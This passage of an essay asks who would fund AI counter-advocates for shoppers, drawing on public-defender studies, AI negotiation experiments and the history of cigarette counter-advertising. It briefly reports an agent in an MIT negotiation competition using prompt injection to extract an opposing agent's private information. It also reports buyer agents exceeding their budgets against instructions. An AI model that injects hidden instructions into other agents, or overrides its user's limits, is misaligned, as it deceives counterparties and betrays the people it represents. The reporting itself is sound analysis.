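Other models allow the parties to misreport the facts. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) considers two opposed parties who can lie at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. Although both parties know everything, only part of the truth reaches the decision-maker.

Adding an advocate can also leave the person being persuaded worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, more disclosure by one side can reduce the other's incentive to disclose. If repair records were expensive to produce, for instance, a retailer might leave more of the disclosure to the customer's AI.

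### The theories applied to the warranty

Suppose the retailer's AI says that the $200 warranty is worth $225, because 45% of machines need a $500 repair and the warranty covers it. The counter-advocate can split this into three claims. The customer can look up the price of a repair and read the clause that says what the warranty covers. If she checks both, it matters little that the retailer's AI writes better. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study likewise relied heavily on quotes that a program had verified.

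Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that a critic helps by pointing to something specific. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in the pairings where debate helped, the critic often gave the judge concrete grounds to reject a solution, such as an input on which a program failed. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The judge in the theory always checks what the critic says, but not every judge in the experiments did.

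The third claim, the 45% figure, is harder. The counter-advocate can identify it as the point in dispute, but the customer can't check it because only the retailer has the records. Neither debate protocol can help at this stage, since both end with a person judging the last claim. A better model without access to the records wouldn't help either.

She can still refuse the warranty unless the retailer proves that more than 40% of machines need a repair. If the warranty cost $40, it would break even at 8%, so a retailer with a true rate of 12% would have a reason to show its records. The rule therefore works for both good and bad offers, provided the retailer can prove its figures at a reasonable cost or has a legal duty to release them. The counter-advocate would have to watch for genuine but irrelevant records, such as a 45% failure rate among machines in busy launderettes.

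Rough public figures may also be enough. If a consumer survey suggests that between 10% and 15% of washing machines need such a repair, the expected payout is between $50 and $75. The customer can turn down a $200 warranty without knowing the exact rate. If the warranty cost $65, she couldn't be sure whether to buy it, but the wrong decision would cost her at most $15 on average.

The retailer's private information is much more dangerous when no such survey exists. For a newly designed machine, a counter-advocate might only be able to say that the rate is between 5% and 50%. The expected payout would then be between $25 and $250, so a customer who bought the warranty for $200 could lose up to $175 on average.

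## Do people with the weaker representative lose out, and do they notice?

Lawyers of unequal ability have long faced the same opponents in court, and AI agents have recently bargained for people in experimental markets. In most of these settings, people with the weaker representative got worse results. In the one AI market where researchers also surveyed participants about this, those with the weaker agent gave little sign of noticing.

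Comparing how the clients of good and bad lawyers fare can mislead, because clients and lawyers choose each other. A well-known lawyer may win often because people with strong cases seek her out. The most reliable evidence comes from cases where lawyers were assigned to clients by chance.

### Lawyers assigned by chance

In the United States, people accused of serious crimes have a right to a publicly funded lawyer if they can't afford one, and many counties employ public defenders for this work. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Supervisors there assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which cases would fall on those dates, so over time each lawyer received a similar mix of cases.

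The data covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. Of the defendants, 39% served time. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th percentile. The better lawyer's clients could also expect sentences 1.2 months shorter, when the average sentence was seven months.

The lawyers averaged about 156 of these cases each, so luck alone would make some lawyers look better than others. But luck doesn't explain why experience also predicted results. Clients of a public defender with ten years in the office spent an average of 17% less time behind bars than clients of one in her first year. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference. Abrams and Yoon caution that the office may have hired only the best graduates of lower-ranked schools, which would make the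 schools look more alike than they are.

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found even larger effects in Philadelphia. From April 1993, every fifth murder defendant who needed a free lawyer went to a public defender organisation, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. In cases from 1994 to 2005, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. These are relative reductions, so a conviction rate of 50% would fall to about 40%.

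The public defenders did not change how many charges their clients were convicted on, so they may have got clients convicted of less serious crimes more often than they got them acquitted outright.

Their advantage probably came more from preparation than eloquence. Two public defenders worked on each case, with investigators and specialists who looked for reasons for a lighter sentence. The team could hire expert witnesses with its own funds, whereas an appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for approval and money. Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers, who described several such obstacles that made appointed lawyers less likely to prepare as well. This gap came mainly from money and information, and giving both sides the same AI model would not close a similar gap between AI advocates.

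Shorter sentences are good for defendants, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. A better lawyer may save an innocent person from prison or help a guilty one avoid it. Some of the decisions must be wrong, though, because random assignment should give both groups of defendants the same share of guilty people. If courts convict 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever share is guilty.

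Evidence from San Francisco supports the same conclusion. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared people accused in the same case, some with public defenders and others with appointed private lawyers. The public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

In all three cities, the defendants faced public prosecutors whichever lawyer they got. Similarly, a shopper faces the same retailer's AI whether her own advocate is good or poor.

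### When a lawyer made no difference

Randomised trials of free legal help in civil cases have produced conflicting results. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a trial at a Harvard student clinic that represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits. A lottery decided who was offered representation. About 76% of people with an offer won their cases, compared with 72% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The offer did delay the decisions.

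This doesn't show that the representatives were useless. Many people who weren't offered a representative found help elsewhere, which made the two groups more alike. The officials who decide such cases also question the parties, so a person without a representative doesn't depend entirely on her own ability to present a case.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy then ran two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. All the tenants could get limited help, such as assistance with court forms, and a lottery decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. In a district court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In a specialised housing court, the offer had no significant effect. The trials differed in the court, the lawyers and the limited help available, so it's hard to say which of these caused the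 different results.

A stronger advocate may add little when the judge actively investigates the case, or when weaker help already covers the essentials. A customer who has found an independent survey of washing-machine repairs might gain little from a more eloquent AI. If she has only the retailer's figures, a better AI could help her more, provided it can find other evidence.

### The party that has done this before

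Having equally good lawyers does not make the two sides equal. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes repeat players, such as insurers and landlords, who deal with the courts often, from "one-shotters", who rarely do. A repeat player can write the contract before there is a dispute, learn which arguments work, and spread the cost of expertise over many cases. It can also accept losing one case to get better results overall.

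Suppose that 100 customers each claim $500 for a repair under the same ambiguous warranty clause. The retailer could pay the five with the strongest cases, for $2,500 in total, and fight one with a weak case. If it wins a ruling that lets it reject the remaining 94 claims, it saves $47,000. Each customer has only $500 at stake and no reason to think about the other 99. Hiring a better lawyer for one of them might only move her into the group the retailer pays.

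A retailer that sells warranties through an AI likewise writes the terms and chooses when during the purchase to make the offer, even if the customer's AI runs on the same model. Galanter's suggested reforms included organising one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players.

### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) assigned stronger and weaker AI representatives to real people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office who had things to sell and gave each a budget of $100. The experiment took place in December 2025:

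1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and any instructions.
2. An AI agent, meaning a system that could act for the person by making and accepting offers, received the results.
3. The agents posted listings and negotiated by chat. They never went back to their owners for approval.
4. The same people's agents traded in four separate markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.
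5. The participants answered a survey about the results of all four markets. Only then did they learn which market was real, and exchange the goods.

In the real market, every agent used Opus, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
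|---|---|---|
| Number of deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained its user 12% to 13% of the price, whether buying or selling. People made five or six deals per market on average, so someone with Haiku would have lost roughly $14 through worse prices alone. In one example, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

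Anthropic estimated these price effects by comparing sales of the same item across markets. But the deals did not happen at random. If Opus agents were also better at finding generous buyers and cheap sellers, the figures may overstate their skill at haggling. This hardly matters to the user, since finding a good seller is part of an agent's job.

Instructions seemed to matter much less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because those sellers had asked for higher prices to begin with. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

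The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. They may have been unusually willing to trust Claude, and their agents had little reason to deceive anyone. Companies competing for customers would have stronger incentives to exploit a weak opponent.

### Trading books for people whose tastes the agent barely knows

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes. Each employee's agent then tried to trade for a book that employee would enjoy. Anthropic repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

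The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half, the cooperative agents, also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, and Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents. The scores were based on Claude's ranking of the books for each person.

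Those rankings were often wrong. Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books and found that the agent agreed with its owner on 61% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. If the traded books were typical, an agent that swapped one book for another it ranked higher would have got its owner a book they preferred only about 61% of the time. A better negotiator would get more of the books it thought its owner wanted, but it could still be wrong about which those were. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, and less because they traded badly.

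A counter-advocate faces the same problem with the warranty, because it needs information about whether the customer could afford a repair. A more capable model won't help much without that information.

### Does the better model always win?

In Project Deal, a better agent helped buyers about as much as sellers. But in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the seller's choice of model mattered far more than the buyer's. They had nine models bargain over the prices of real consumer products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

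With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer models. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points between seller models. On a $640 washing machine, the customer's choice of model would change the average price by up to about $17, and the retailer's choice would change it by up to about $95.

If this holds generally, a customer gains little from upgrading her agent. But GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in the comparison, and a seller that gives in easily to everyone can't show much about which buyer is better. The seller also knows the wholesale cost, which may give a capable model more information to use. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the products existed only as descriptions, whereas the participants in Project Deal owned the goods.

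Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyer agents broke their instructions by spending more than their budgets or paying more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets settled sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. A user might therefore get a better deal by telling her agent she has less money than she does.

When models come from different companies, the more capable ones do not consistently take a larger share of the surplus, which is the total gain the two sides can make by trading. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and measured how the agents divided the surplus. A buyer and a seller in a supply chain had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was.

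When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Identical agents can therefore get unequal shares because one is buying and the other is selling. The pattern persisted when models from different companies bargained. The most capable Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to another company's model, while Google's kept 48%.

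Capability mattered more when both models came from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Less capable models were also more likely to accept contracts that lost them money. One side did so in 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, 0.6% of those between mid-level models, and none of those between the most capable. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that the deal is profitable, which could give a weak agent much of the protection it needs without making it a better negotiator.

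Instructions had a large effect in this experiment. Those about patience, meaning how much each side should mind a delay, influenced how the agents split the surplus more than anything else did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may mostly change its tone, whereas telling it that waiting does it little harm changes which offers it should accept. That difference could explain why instructions had so little effect in Anthropic's experiments.

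An international competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT also suggests that instructions matter. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in 182,812 negotiations, and the strategies in those instructions were a central influence on the results. Competitors trying to win probably find better strategies than employees answering a question about their bargaining style.

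According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in the competition used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led the opposing agent to reveal private information. This would not work on a person, and Vaccaro says more generally that persuading an AI takes different methods from persuading a human. A customer's agent could therefore write excellent arguments and still lose because it revealed the most she was willing to pay.

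### A price has no right answer

Most of these experiments tested whether an agent could get a better price, which is different from testing whether it could help someone reach the truth. Suppose a warranty costs the retailer $70 to provide, including administration. A customer who would struggle to pay for a repair values it at $110, so the surplus is

$110 − $70 = $40.

At a price of $80, the customer gains $30 and the retailer gains $10. At $100, the customer gains $10 and the retailer gains $30. A stronger agent for the retailer may move the price from $80 to $100, but the total gain is still $40, and both sides are better off than with no sale. Any price between $70 and $110 is acceptable to both, so there is no single correct price as there would be a correct answer to a factual question.

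In the bargaining experiments, the agents' price limits were set outside the negotiation. The employees in Project Deal stated their prices before trading began, and Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer a budget. An agent that knows the customer will pay at most $110 should reject an offer at $200, however well the retailer's AI argues. As long as the agent respects her limit, the most she can lose from its weaker bargaining is her share of the $40.

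Persuasion can change the limit itself. If the retailer's AI convinces the customer that the machines break down far more often than they do, she may think $200 is a good price. She then pays $90 more than the warranty is worth to her, even though nobody broke her instructions. The loss depends on how wrong her beliefs become, and it could be much larger for a more expensive product.

The bargaining results therefore can't be used to estimate judge accuracy. An agent that sells a bike for $27 more isn't necessarily better at convincing a person of a false claim. Price bargaining also has no equivalent of the advantage a debater gets from arguing for the truth, and the agents in these markets usually had to persuade another AI instead of a person.

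The lawyer studies come closer because judges and juries have to decide what happened, but much of the lawyers' work is still bargaining. More than 90% of criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and Abrams and Yoon suspect that the Las Vegas lawyers got different results partly because they negotiated pleas differently. The 14-point gap in their study therefore doesn't measure how much better one lawyer was at persuading a jury.

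### Why people may not notice

In Project Deal, the people with the weaker agent, Haiku, lost money and seemed largely unaware of it. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People with Opus were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a 7-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance.

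The fairness averages may hide some complaints. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, people whose Haiku agents sold too cheaply and people whose Haiku agents paid too much would give ratings on opposite sides of 4. Those ratings would cancel out in the average even if both groups had noticed their bad deals.

The participants' rankings of the markets avoid that problem. Of the people who took the survey, 28 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the result from Haiku, the weaker agent. This difference is not statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer Opus. But the experiment was too small to rule out that people noticed their disadvantage to some degree.

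Some of them may have had good reasons for their rankings. A person might prefer a book she wanted at $12 to a slightly cheaper one she didn't. The losses were also only two or three dollars a deal, and second-hand goods have no obvious correct price. People might be quicker to notice a bad deal on a car, because they can look up what others pay.

On the other hand, the survey made the disadvantage easier to notice than it would be in a shop. It showed participants their results from all four markets, including two where everyone had the strongest model. A shopper sees only the deal her own agent made. In the bookshop experiment, most people in the active-persuasion group never noticed the AI's bias.

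A criminal defendant can't make this comparison either, because he never learns what sentence another lawyer would have obtained. Courts will overturn a conviction over a lawyer's performance only if it fell below a minimum standard, so most differences in ability have no remedy. Even severe failures can take years to establish. Roberto Miranda was charged with murder in Las Vegas in 1982 and sentenced to death after an inexperienced public defender represented him. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1996 because his defense had been inadequate, and the county paid him $5 million in 2004. His lawsuit prompted the review that led the office to assign cases at random.

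The warranty would give a customer even less information. Most buyers never need a covered repair and may be relieved that the machine worked. No buyer can learn the average payout from a single purchase, but the retailer can see it in its records.

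## Who would pay for the user's advocate?

A customer who wrongly buys the $200 warranty loses $140 on average. If we ignore the cost of running the scheme, the retailer gains that $140, so both sides have the same amount at stake in a single sale. But the retailer makes the same sale many times, so it can afford to spend far more on winning the argument.

Suppose the retailer spends $2 million training and testing a sales AI that talks to 200,000 customers, or $10 per conversation. If each extra sale earns the retailer $140, it recovers the money by persuading one extra customer in 14 to buy. A customer who stands to lose $140 would not spend $2 million on an advocate to prevent that.

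If 200,000 customers shared a counter-advocate, they could match the retailer for $10 each. But somebody would have to pay to build it before knowing how many people would sign up. With only 2,000 customers, the cost would be $1,000 each.

### A contest over one sale

Economists have a simple model for contests like this, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the retailer spends x₁ and the customer spends x₂, then

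chance that the retailer prevails = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂).

Let V₁ be what winning is worth to the retailer and V₂ what it is worth to the customer. Each side keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. For the retailer, an extra dollar adds about V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)², and for the customer it adds about V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)². At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own spending, both amounts equal one dollar. It follows that x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, and therefore

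chance that the retailer prevails = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

If both sides value the sale at $140, each wins half the time. But a customer who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the warranty is a bad deal will value the dispute at $14, and the retailer will win 91% of the time (140/154).

| | Customer values the dispute at $140 | Customer values it at $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer spends | $35.00 | $11.57 |
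| Customer spends | $35.00 | $1.16 |
| Retailer prevails | 50% | 91% |
| Customer's average loss, including her spending | $105 | $128 |

The retailer spends less and wins more often in the second case because it faces little opposition. If someone gave the customer a better advocate, the retailer would have a reason to spend more too. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, warns of this kind of costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. In the example, the two sides would spend $70 arguing over $140, but the customer would still lose less overall than if she had hardly defended herself.

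This is only an illustration, and it leaves out truth because the chance of winning depends on money alone. We can add truth with the ratings from the earlier example. Outspending the other side ten to one gives the same odds as a 400-point rating lead. If truth gives the customer a 200-point advantage, the retailer's chance of selling the bad warranty falls from 91% to 76%. The illustration probably also overstates the effect of spending. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI model trained with ten times as much computation was only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive.

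### Who has a reason to pay?

In this model, the customer's chances depend on how much the payer values her winning. Few possible payers would value it at the full $140.

| Payer | Reason to pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Avoids the loss herself | May not see the danger or be able to judge the advocate's quality |
| Rival sellers | May win her business | Gain nothing from exposing a claim that helps them too |
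| The platform | Wants customers to trust it and return | Often earns a share of each sale |
| Insurers and employers | Save money when she makes certain choices | Have no stake in most purchases |
| Consumer organisations | Have members who want protection | Other people can benefit without joining |
| The state | Can protect people who cannot pay | May cut the budget or side with the industry |
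| Sellers, through a levy | Have no choice | Will lobby against it and may raise prices |

Some users would probably pay. After Project Deal, 46% of participants told Anthropic they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. But that agent got them things they wanted, while a counter-advocate often succeeds by preventing a purchase. The $140 it saves the customer doesn't appear on the bill where she sees its subscription fee.

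An insurer or employer that pays for the advocate may influence its advice. A health insurer saves money when a patient turns down a treatment, whether or not she needs it. Its AI could therefore be good at finding flaws in a clinic's sales pitch but still advise her against treatment she needs.

### Why rivals stay quiet

A rival retailer would willingly tell the customer that a competitor's washing machines break down more often. But if it also sells overpriced warranties, it has no reason to warn her about them, because it would be paying to reduce its own sales.

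Rivals sometimes reveal a problem that affects the whole industry. According to the magazine Regulation (1986), Business Week wrote in 1953 that cigarette companies had built their market by "screaming at the top of their lungs about nicotine, cigarette hangovers, smoker's cough". Each brand presented itself as the mild one, which reminded smokers that cigarettes might harm them. But the companies wanted worried smokers to change brands, and none had a reason to suggest quitting.

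Regulators can make it easier for rival sellers to criticise each other. EBSCO's *Federal Trade Commission Begins to Endorse Comparative Advertising* describes how the commission, a US consumer protection agency, pressed television networks in the early 1970s to let advertisers name competing brands. All three national networks had agreed by the end of 1973. Comparative advertising helps shoppers choose between two warranties more than it helps them decide whether to buy one at all.

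Companies that sell an alternative to a product have a stronger reason to pay for arguments against it. The National Cancer Institute's *An Overview of Media Interventions in Tobacco Control* (2020) reports that between 1999 and 2003, makers of products for quitting smoking were the largest single sponsor of anti-smoking advertising on American television. The average household could have seen about ten of their advertisements a month, compared with five from public health campaigns. A repair firm that charges by the visit might likewise pay for an AI that argues against warranties, but the firm would have a reason to make that AI understate the cost of repairs.

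Unlike a seller pitching to a shopper, a candidate in an election usually faces an opponent who has a lot to gain from winning and can raise money to answer the candidate's claims. But some candidates run unopposed or against someone with almost no money, and a ballot measure can set a wealthy industry against voters who each have little at stake. Even well-funded opponents may leave a false claim unanswered if it suits them both.

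### Free airtime against cigarettes

In the late 1960s, American broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials had to give free airtime to opponents of smoking. The rule came from the fairness doctrine, which required stations that presented one side of a controversial public issue to present the other. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, had complained that WCBS-TV in New York showed cigarette commercials without giving anyone a chance to reply. He wanted roughly as much free time as the commercials got.

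The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, agreed that the doctrine applied but refused to require equal time. *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967) required stations to give the health risks "a significant amount of time each week". An occasional programme would not be enough, because WCBS-TV was running cigarette commercials for five to ten minutes a day. Each station could choose the exact amount and format.

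The FCC set no fixed ratio, but the National Cancer Institute describes the requirement as one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials and values the donated airtime at nearly $200 million. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981) report in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* that the three networks broadcast 1,560 anti-smoking messages in 1970, worth $75 million, or about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

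Some stations did much less. In one FCC case, a dissenting commissioner pointed out that WNEW-TV had shown 63 cigarette commercials in prime time over 19 days and no anti-smoking messages. The majority only mildly reproached the station.

Lewit and colleagues estimated the broadcasts' effect on teenagers from a national health survey. About a third of the 5,308 young people aged 12 to 17 in their sample had answered before the broadcasts began, and the rest answered while they were running. After adjusting for cigarette prices, family income and other differences, the researchers found that the share who smoked was 3.0 percentage points lower during the broadcasts. The difference fell from 5.2 points in the first year to 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third.

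The survey covered only four years, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the broadcasts from other trends. But they found that each extra hour of television viewing was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking before the broadcasts, and only a 0.3-point higher chance during them. We would expect this drop if the messages were working, and a general decline in smoking would not explain it as easily.

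Studies disagree about whether the broadcasts reduced total cigarette consumption. Three that Lewit and colleagues discuss found that they did, while a fourth attributed the whole decline to a delayed reaction to the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The National Cancer Institute concludes from several studies that the broadcasts essentially cancelled out the effect of cigarette advertising.

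If so, the outspent side did better than its share of the airtime would suggest. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* offers a possible reason. Cigarette companies advertised mainly to take smokers from each other, so much of their spending did nothing to increase smoking overall, while every anti-smoking message argued against smoking. A counter-advocate couldn't count on this advantage, because the retailer's AI can put all its effort into selling the warranty.

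The broadcasts also reached people who would not have looked for health advice. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, poorer Americans responded relatively little to health scares in the press in the 1950s but much more to the television campaign. Similarly, a counter-advocate inside the retailer's chat window might reach people who would never install one themselves.

### How the cigarette companies ended the debate

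Stations had to run the free anti-smoking messages because they ran cigarette commercials. When Congress banned the commercials from television and radio in January 1971, that requirement ended, and the number of anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level.

Doron argues that the industry wanted this result. In 1969, the chairman of the Tobacco Institute's executive committee offered to withdraw all broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress protected the companies from antitrust law. By withdrawing together, the companies could save money without losing customers to each other, and they would get rid of the anti-smoking messages. They spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970.

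Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while the free messages were on the air. In the five years after the ban, total sales rose by 2.5% a year. The comparison overstates the change because total sales grow with the population, and Doron himself attributes part of the increase to milder cigarettes. Lewit and colleagues estimated that for teenagers the ban was neither better nor worse than the free messages.

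If a rule required a retailer to let a user's advocate into its chat window, the retailer could move its sales pitch to a phone call or an app that the rule did not cover. It might instead stop using a persuasive AI, which would protect customers at no cost to them.

### The 1972 proposal

Advertisers had warned the FCC that critics of alcohol, aspirin, sweets and table salt would demand free airtime next. The commission replied that it would rarely, if ever, extend the ruling, because no other advertised product threatened the health of millions of people in normal use.

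Complaints about other products soon followed. In 1970, WNBC-TV declined to give environmentalists time to answer car and petrol commercials, so they complained to the FCC. The FCC rejected the complaint, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Other complainants then cited that reversal in an FCC case about advertisements for a Chevron petrol.

In 1972, the FTC urged the FCC to order "counter-advertising" more widely. Time magazine found the idea inviting and imagined environmentalists replying to ads from detergent manufacturers and oil companies. The FCC was already reviewing the fairness doctrine, and more than 120 people and organisations sent it comments. In 1974, the FCC decided to stop applying the doctrine to product advertising. An appeals court later left that decision in place in an opinion by Judge McGowan.

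The FTC's proposal therefore never took effect, and nobody could measure whether it would have worked. Some of its problems would be smaller with AI. A station that broadcasts a free reply loses a minute it could have sold, and everyone watching has to see the reply. An AI counter-advocate could reply just to the customers who want it, so no regulator would need to decide which products are controversial enough to deserve a reply. Someone would still have to pay for its training and its information about each product.

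### Making sellers pay

By 1979, according to Doron, the FTC was informally considering a fund for anti-smoking advertisements, paid for by the tobacco industry. Unlike free airtime, such a fund would not disappear when the companies stopped advertising on television.

American states later did something similar with cigarette taxes and with money from a 1998 legal settlement with the tobacco companies. From 1990 onwards, 44 states ran media campaigns against smoking, 80% of which began after the settlement. Several campaigns appear to have worked. But their funding was not guaranteed, because state governments could spend the money on other things. The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) reports that funds for the Massachusetts programme reached $43 million in 1995 and then declined. Across 37 states, the average household could have seen 1.3 state anti-smoking advertisements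 a month in 1999 and 3.6 in 2002, but the figure fell to 3.2 in 2003 as states cut their budgets.

*Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* found that attempts to quit smoking increased over the period but levelled off when the state reduced its advertising. Other events could have contributed, but this suggests that a campaign needs steady funding. Steady funding would matter even more for a counter-advocate, which has to keep up with a retailer that constantly updates its AI.

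Sellers who pay for a user's advocate should not control it. Two tobacco companies started their own campaigns against youth smoking in 1998, and from 1999 to 2003 households could have seen almost as many such advertisements from tobacco companies as from public health campaigns. A company that profits from smoking has little reason to make these advertisements effective.

Courts can also order a seller to correct its claims, but they may take too long to help a shopper. According to *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, the US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 for misleading the public. The companies' corrective advertisements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

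### Utility consumer advocates

Many American states already pay for a permanent advocate to argue against sellers of electricity. A state commission holds hearings that resemble a court case, then decides how much profit a private electricity company may earn and what it may charge. The National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains that customers had a lot at stake in these hearings but could not realistically take part on their own.

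Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. Some offices get their money from the state budget and others from a fee on electricity bills. The National Council on Electricity Policy also lists membership dues, donations and intervenor compensation as funding sources. Intervenor compensation reimburses groups for taking part in hearings.

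Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 reviews of electricity prices between 1980 and 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower, and households paid less relative to businesses. The lower return reduced the average company's operating income by $7.9 million a year, or 3.7%, which implies an operating income of about $214 million. A small office therefore made a difference against much richer opponents. RMI, an energy research organisation, cites an estimate that advocates in some states reduced the average household's electricity bill by $42 a year.

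The researchers adjusted statistically for other differences between the states, but some of those differences may still have affected the results. Lower profits also don't necessarily mean that a commission decided more accurately. If it sets profits too low, the company may not be able to maintain its network.

The advocates have advantages that a shopper's AI lacks. They have a right to see all the evidence that the company gives the commission. They also appear in many cases and can learn from each. And the commission has to justify its decision, because a court may overturn a decision that ignores the evidence.

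In a 2006 Illinois case, for example, Commonwealth Edison wanted to raise its prices by $337 million a year and earn a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. It did not accept everything the group proposed, but it commented on the value of the group's approach. A retailer's customer, by contrast, is both the judge and the person the seller is trying to persuade, and nothing obliges her to consider her advocate's evidence before she buys.

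Public funding of this kind depends on politics. Holburn finds in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were unsure of re-election, perhaps to protect their supporters from a future government. But Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, so an office may be hard to remove once it exists.

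Without such an office, the largest customers may dominate. According to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), organisations of large industrial and commercial users did most of the arguing on behalf of consumers. Each had enough at stake to justify paying for lawyers and experts, unlike a single household. A counter-advocate that relied on voluntary contributions could also end up serving its biggest customers.

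### Public defenders

The US Constitution gives defendants a right to a lawyer, so even a legislature that underfunds public defenders can't decide that poor defendants will go without lawyers. A shopper has no comparable right, so a government could pay for her advocate one year and stop the next.

Public defence also shows that the state can pay for someone to argue against it. The prosecutor and the public defender are both paid with public money, so the defender's loyalty to the client depends on professional rules and on giving the prosecutor no say in the defence. A counter-advocate funded by a levy on retailers would need similar independence from them.

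The studies of these lawyers did not compare defence and prosecution budgets, so they can't show how defenders do when prosecutors spend far more. They do suggest that a better-resourced defence helps, since the Philadelphia public defenders probably owed their results to better preparation. Anyone who funds a counter-advocate for shoppers would likewise need to pay for repair data and testing as well as access to a good model.

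## Who supplies such advocates today, and will sellers deal with them?

In late 2026, a shopper who wants an AI on her side usually has to get it from a technology company. She can ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT to find the flaws in a warranty, or use a personal agent, which logs in to websites and carries out tasks for her. The best-known agents run errands, recover money and haggle over bills, but their suppliers don't mainly offer them to critique what the user is about to buy.

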